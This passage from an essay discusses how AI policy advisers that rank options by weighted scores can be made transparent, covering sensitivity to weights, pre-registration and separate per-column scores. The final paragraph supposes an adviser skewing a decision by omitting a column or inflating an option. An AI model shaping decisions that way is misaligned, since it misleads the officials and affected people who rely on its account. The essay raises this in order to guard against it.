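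Publishing the weights shows only part of how the adviser reached its recommendation. Officials also need to know how it chose the measures, converted them to a common scale and arrived at the numbers, since each step can change which option comes first. They can also test how far the weights would have to move before a different option came first. If C's lead disappears when the combined weight on the total and the average falls from 60% to 59%, the recommendation mostly reflects the choice of weights.

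A dashboard shifts the same power to the official. She can quote the total if she wants option C or the lowest level if she wants B. Cost-benefit analysts already face this problem. Manski discusses a review of criminal justice policy by Domínguez-Rivera and Raphael, who point out that their method would favour moving police from a poor neighbourhood to a rich one, because richer people can pay more for safety. They still want the method to be a principal input to decisions, alongside a careful analysis of equity. When the two analyses conflict, an official can follow whichever she prefers.

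Barnett and colleagues try to prevent such choices by asking users to set the weights before the search begins, rather than pick from a list of good policies afterwards. They argue that this makes users state their trade-offs openly. But the tool also makes it easy to try different weights, and they tried seven sets themselves. An official could do the same and publish only the run she liked. This would be harder if she had to register the weights in advance and publish every run.

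An official can still quote the wrong column, but other people can see the rest of the table. If a minister defends option C by its average of 8.34, a journalist can point to the ten evictions in the same row. With a single total, the developers would have decided during training how much those evictions count, and neither the minister nor the journalist might know that anyone had made that choice.

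With separate scores, developers could also reward the adviser for forecasting each column accurately, whichever policy comes out ahead, and test it on past policies whose results are known. This training would not reward it for making option C look better than it is. The adviser could still influence the decision by leaving out a column, so officials should choose the columns themselves and ask the people affected what is missing.
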